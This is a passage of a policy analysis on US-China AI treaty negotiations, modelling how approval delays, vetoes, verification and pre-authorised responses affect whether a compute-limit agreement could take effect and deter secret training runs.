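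Much of the record fits the models. The negotiators kept chip controls, the sharpest conflict, out of the September talks. China accepted the incident channel within five days of the American proposal, so both governments can move fast when a promise requires little of them. No legislature has blocked a limit on AI training, because neither government has proposed one. Trump himself opposes such rules, so for now the Senate hardly constrains him, although negotiators may have expected a limit to fail at home.

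Conflict explains other parts of the record less well. Both governments called the Geneva meeting constructive, and China publicly expected a second round, yet they took 28 months to hold another meeting whose main purpose was to exchange views. Competition was fierce at both the start and the end of that gap, so the change of president seems a better explanation for much of it. Trump's officials judged the same rivalry differently from Biden's. An explanation based on national interests therefore depends on whose judgement of those interests counts, which can change with an election in the United States.

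The reason for the return to talks is less clear. By September 2026, AI risk had become a prominent political issue in the United States, which may have pushed the administration towards an agreement. But AI had also become more dangerous. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. A government that cared only about national security would also have wanted a warning system by then. Voters and officials were reacting to the same events, so the timing fits both explanations.

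Governments whose interests conflict on one subject can still strike a bargain across several. For example, the United States could allow more chip exports in return for inspections, if Congress and the Commerce Department agreed. But the value of that trade is uncertain. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply. If Beijing no longer wants the chips much, the deal would be hard to reach even if American domestic politics did not block it.

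The incident channel is the best case for isolating the effect of delay, because both governments say they want it, it restricts no company's research, and it needs no legislative approval. Officials should need a few months at most to name contacts and agree on a threshold. If the channel opens early in 2027, administrative delay would be enough to explain the wait. If several more leaders' meetings pass without either side naming a contact, at least one government probably wants the announcement more than the channel. Even if the channel opens on time, it could go unanswered in its first crisis, as the defence link did in 2023.

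## A model that combines approval and delay

An AI agreement can fail before it takes effect, because a domestic body rejects it or takes too long to approve it, or afterwards, because nobody responds to a violation in time. Fearon combined two such phases in one model, in which states first bargain over the terms and then enforce them. The model below keeps that structure but replaces the bargaining with domestic approvals. Its numbers illustrate how delays and vetoes combine and are not a forecast for any real treaty.

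### Phase one: approval before the terms go out of date

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have agreed on a limit on training compute. Five bodies still have to approve it: the American agencies concerned, the Senate, Congress as a whole (which must pass a law to implement the limit), China's ministries, and the Standing Committee of China's legislature. Each takes four months on average, with a constant hazard rate of *u* = 1/4 a month.

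Meanwhile, the terms may become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Two years after negotiators set a fixed compute limit, it would allow a model that would originally have needed nine times the limit. The illustration therefore assumes that the terms last two years on average, which is a hazard rate of *h* = 1/24 a month.

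A single body finishes before the terms become outdated with probability *u*/(*u* + *h*) = 0.857. If the five bodies act one after another, the chance that all finish in time is

[*u*/(*u* + *h*)]⁵ = 0.46

If all five start together, the first approval arrives at a rate of 5*u*, the next at 4*u*, and so on. The chance is then

5*u*/(5*u* + *h*) × 4*u*/(4*u* + *h*) × 3*u*/(3*u* + *h*) × 2*u*/(2*u* + *h*) × *u*/(*u* + *h*) = 0.70

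So far no body has said no. If each approves with probability 0.9, independently of the others, both results must be multiplied by 0.9⁵, or 0.59:

| Order of approvals | Average time | All finish in time | All finish in time and approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 20 months | 46% | 27% |
| Each country's bodies in turn, both countries at once | 14 months | 58% | 34% |
| All at once | 9 months | 70% | 41% |

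The middle row is the most realistic. The Senate can hardly vote on a text that American agencies are still changing, but it does not have to wait for Beijing. It might still choose to wait, because senators may want China to commit first. If both legislatures think this way, the process will take longer than the middle row shows.

The result depends heavily on how long the terms last. If they last one year instead of two, the chance that all five bodies finish in time falls to 24 per cent when the bodies act in sequence and 50 per cent when they act in parallel. If the terms last only two months, the shortest revision period that Scholefield and colleagues report from the literature, the chance is just 5 per cent even when the bodies act in parallel.

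### Phase two: an answer before the window closes

If China secretly breaks the limit, the United States has 12 months to respond, the window that Gan calculates for the start of a pause. Restarting the American programme takes one of those months, which leaves 11 for discovery and authorisation. But inspectors discover the violation after 18 months on average, the fastest detection that both countries would pay for in Gan's model.

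If one body must authorise the response and takes four months on average, the chance of responding in time is

1 − [*u* exp(−*qT*) − *q* exp(−*uT*)]/(*u* − *q*)

where *q* is the hazard rate of discovery (1/18), *u* is again 1/4, and *T* is 11 months. The table also shows what happens with no vote, with several votes in turn, and with faster inspectors:

| Who must authorise the response | Discovery takes 18 months on average | Discovery takes 6 months on average |
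|---|---|---|
| nobody, because the treaty already does | 46% | 84% |
| one body | 32% | 65% |
| two bodies in turn | 19% | 42% |
| all five bodies in turn | 2% | 5% |

With Gan's payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of a timely response reaches 32 per cent. If the response needs a single ordinary vote, that chance is only just high enough on the first day, and the window for responding shrinks from then on. With a response authorised in advance, the same agreement could last almost 15 months. The faster inspectors in the last column would relax this constraint, but both countries would pay for them only if inspections cost a third of what Gan assumes.

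### Running the model

The formulas cover simple cases. A simulation can handle shrinking windows, shared opposition and bodies that stall:

1. List the bodies that must approve the treaty, and which of them can work at the same time.
2. Calculate the chance of answering a violation in time. If it is too low to deter cheating, stop, since serious talks are unlikely.
3. Draw each body's decision. To represent shared opposition, first draw an event, such as a change of government, that affects several bodies.
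4. Draw how long each body takes. Add the times of bodies that act in turn, and take the longest of those that act at once.
5. Draw the date on which the terms become outdated. If it comes before the last approval, record a failure or send the text back to the negotiators.
6. If the treaty takes effect, shorten the response window each month and check whether either side now gains by cheating. When one does, draw the times for discovery and authorisation and compare their total with the window.
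7. Repeat 10,000 times, which reduces random error to about half a percentage point, then change one input and start again.

The random error is trivial beside the uncertainty in the inputs:

| Input | Value here | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies and their order | five, in two national tracks | mostly known from each country's rules |
| Time for each approval | 4 months | can be estimated from treaty records |
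| Chance of each approval | 0.9 | largely a guess |
| Life of the terms | 24 months | progress in algorithms can be measured, but how much is too much is a judgement |
| Time to discover a violation | 18 months | a guess until inspectors run trials |
| Response window | 12 months, then shrinking | Gan's illustrative model |
| Time to authorise a response | 4 months per body | past emergency votes give a range |

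Five successive approvals averaging four months each would take less than 19 months half of the time, somewhat faster than the two-year median for investment treaties. Approval rates are harder to estimate from past treaties because governments avoid signing ones that they expect to be rejected. The speed of emergency votes varies widely. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took six months to pass the aid for Ukraine that President Biden requested in October 2023. A vote on how to respond to a secret training run might be more like the vote on Ukraine aid, since the evidence would be technical and the other side would deny it.

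The response window deserves the most scrutiny. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, Gan's agreement would end at month 10.9 rather than month 18.9, even with an instant response.

### Shared opposition and deliberate stalling

The independence assumption matters less for the first attempt than for later ones. If the five bodies always voted the same way, and each still approved 90 per cent of the time, the chance of success in the two-track version would rise from 34 to 53 per cent, because the treaty would face one shared risk of refusal instead of five separate ones. The danger is that polarisation lowers the approval rate as well as linking the votes. A political movement with a 41 per cent chance of blocking every vote does as much damage to the first attempt as five bodies that each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, but trying again achieves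 little until the movement loses power.

Stalling lengthens the time a body takes, and how long it lasts depends on incentives. Suppose the Senate holds out for better terms for as long as a state does in Fearon's war of attrition, which averages 15 months when the discount rate is 0.80 and the two possible deals are worth 4 and 2. The chance of success then falls from 34 to 26 per cent. If the deals were instead worth 3.5 and 2.5, there would be less to fight over. Fearon's general formula gives an expected delay of five months in that case, which would barely reduce the chance of success. Negotiators who split the gains evenly may therefore save more time than any procedural reform would.

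### Skipping or postponing the votes

Lawyers have several ways to get an agreement working sooner. Applied to the two-track version, three of them change phase one as follows:

| Device | Chance of taking effect | Average time if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 14 months |
| Executive agreement, no Senate treaty vote | 43% | 11 months |
| Executive agreement, and no new law needed | 51% | 9 months |
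| Provisional application after agencies and ministries agree | 64% | 6 months |
| A limit that officials can keep up to date | up to 59% | 14 months |

An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds vote in the Senate, but it may still need approval from Congress. A 1961 American law bars the government from agreeing to limit the country's armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with authority from Congress, and an AI limit that covered military models could well fall under it. The closest precedent is the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, which both houses approved by joint resolution. It took effect just over four months after signature, as did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two countries signed on the same day and which went through the Senate. Both had broad support, and in such cases the choice of procedure hardly affects the timing.

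The usual objection to joining an agreement without Senate approval is that membership may not last. The United States joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. But Senate approval gives less protection than it seems to. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, without a Senate vote. The stronger reason to seek approval is that a president who persuades 67 senators has probably persuaded some from the other party, whose next president would then have less reason to leave.

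In the illustration, the limit starts eight months sooner if the governments apply the treaty provisionally while their legislatures consider it, though the legislatures can still end the limit when they vote. Provisional arrangements can last for decades, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the mid-1990s. This may be partly because provisional application removes the pressure to finish. In Fearon's model, the expected delay is longer when the two sides lose less by having no deal, and legislatures that already have most of a treaty's benefits lose little by holding out.

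Applying a treaty before ratification can greatly reduce its legitimacy. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but its parliament never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal nonetheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Legislators who remember that case may object to provisional limits on AI, especially if companies must dismantle something they cannot easily rebuild if legislators later reject the treaty.

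### Keeping the limit up to date

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds every party unless enough of them object by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses this procedure for technical rules on pollution. The IMO describes a process that goes from submission and drafting through adoption to "deemed acceptance" and entry into force. BIMCO (2025), a shipping association, values the certainty of this procedure. New rules take effect on a known date at least 16 months after adoption, whereas a new convention has to wait for explicit ratifications.

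Sixteen months between the vote and the change taking effect would be slow for AI. If efficiency tripled each year, an AI limit would lose more than three-quarters of its strictness in that time. Negotiators could choose a shorter period, but a dispute over shipping emissions shows a problem that no deadline would solve.

In April 2025 the agency approved a draft framework to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, and planned to adopt it that October under the tacit procedure. The United States campaigned against it. According to Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships, delegates became more sharply divided over the tacit procedure itself, and opponents wanted the explicit procedure used for new treaties. S&P Global reports that 57 countries then backed a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year, while 49 opposed it and 21 abstained.

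A year later, on 4 December 2026, governments put off adoption for a second time, although most supported the core of the design. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries. The agency's secretary-general defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would make the later technical work harder. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. Tacit acceptance had removed the wait for ratification, so opponents fought adoption instead. Opponents would probably do the same over an AI limit, because lowering it could be worth billions to some companies and might affect the military balance.

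The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from technical changes, which pass if its executive council recommends them and no party objects within 90 days. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, the parties used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists, effective June 2020. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the distinction between amendments and technical changes for AI.

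In the illustration, suppose officials could change the limit so that the agreement never became outdated. Its chance of success would rise from 34 to 59 per cent if the legislatures were just as willing to approve it. The benefit would disappear if the change lowered the chance of approval by each of the Senate, Congress and the Standing Committee from 90 to about 75 per cent.

### Responses authorised in advance

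The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

If a state or anyone else is about to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft describes these as a last resort, with sanctions expected to come first except in an emergency. The other parties promise in advance not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. The United States or China seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Scher and colleagues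 cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the 2025 air strikes by Israel and the United States, but Iran had not agreed to either.

Economic penalties are a safer precedent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any participant start a 30-day countdown, after which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant no permanent member could protect Iran with its veto. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025. The sanctions returned on schedule a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the mechanism worked only for the states that accepted it.

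A faster response also leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false. Suppose false alarms occur once a year on average, and investigators take one month on average to recognise one. If the treaty authorises a restart after a fixed delay, the risks are:

| Delay before restart | Real violation answered in time | False alarm causes a restart within six months |
|---|---|---|
| one week | 48% | 32% |
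| one month | 46% | 17% |
| two months | 43% | 7% |
| three months | 39% | 2% |

Waiting two months instead of one week makes a timely answer slightly less likely but prevents more than three-quarters of the accidental restarts. It also shortens the agreement, which in Gan's model would end in about month 11 instead of month 18. A treaty could reduce this drawback by authorising reversible steps immediately, such as moving chips and recalling staff, while holding back the training run until investigators had reported. The rival might still see those preparations as violations in themselves, so the treaty would need to say which ones are allowed.

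### A council of two

Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China and can later admit others. Either country can veto any decision. Two governments that broadly share an aim will reach consensus far more often than the 128 parties to the weapons convention in Geneva, and the council can act without convening the agreement's other parties.

The council has unusually wide powers. It can amend the agreement by consensus among its members, and the change binds every other party without a vote or a new ratification. France or India would therefore accept in advance any amendment the United States and China later agreed on. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members and normally decides by majority.

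A small council has the most trouble when it suspects one of its own members. Under the draft, a government must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling for a challenge inspection. But the call needs consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would still have its own satellites and other intelligence, as well as all the data collected by the draft's technical body, but these would not get inspectors into a site that the other country refused to open.

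In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two countries had a joint commission for such complaints, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this deadlock by letting a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An AI council with two members could let either one order an inspection, within the draft's limit of 20 a year in each country.

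The veto also affects updates to the limit. The head of the technical body can tighten it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve. If they disagree, the old limit returns and becomes weaker as algorithms improve, which favours the country that wanted less restraint. The treaty could instead cut the limit by two-thirds every year unless both countries agreed to stop. That would match the recent pace of progress, though it would tighten the rules too far if the draft's ban on research into better algorithms worked.

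Leaving is deliberately hard. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. A long notice period gives the other side time to prepare, but only if the departing government observes it. A superpower that had decided to race would be more likely to keep its chips and break the agreement openly. The stricter exit terms might also lose votes in phase one, because legislators would be approving a commitment they could not safely reverse.
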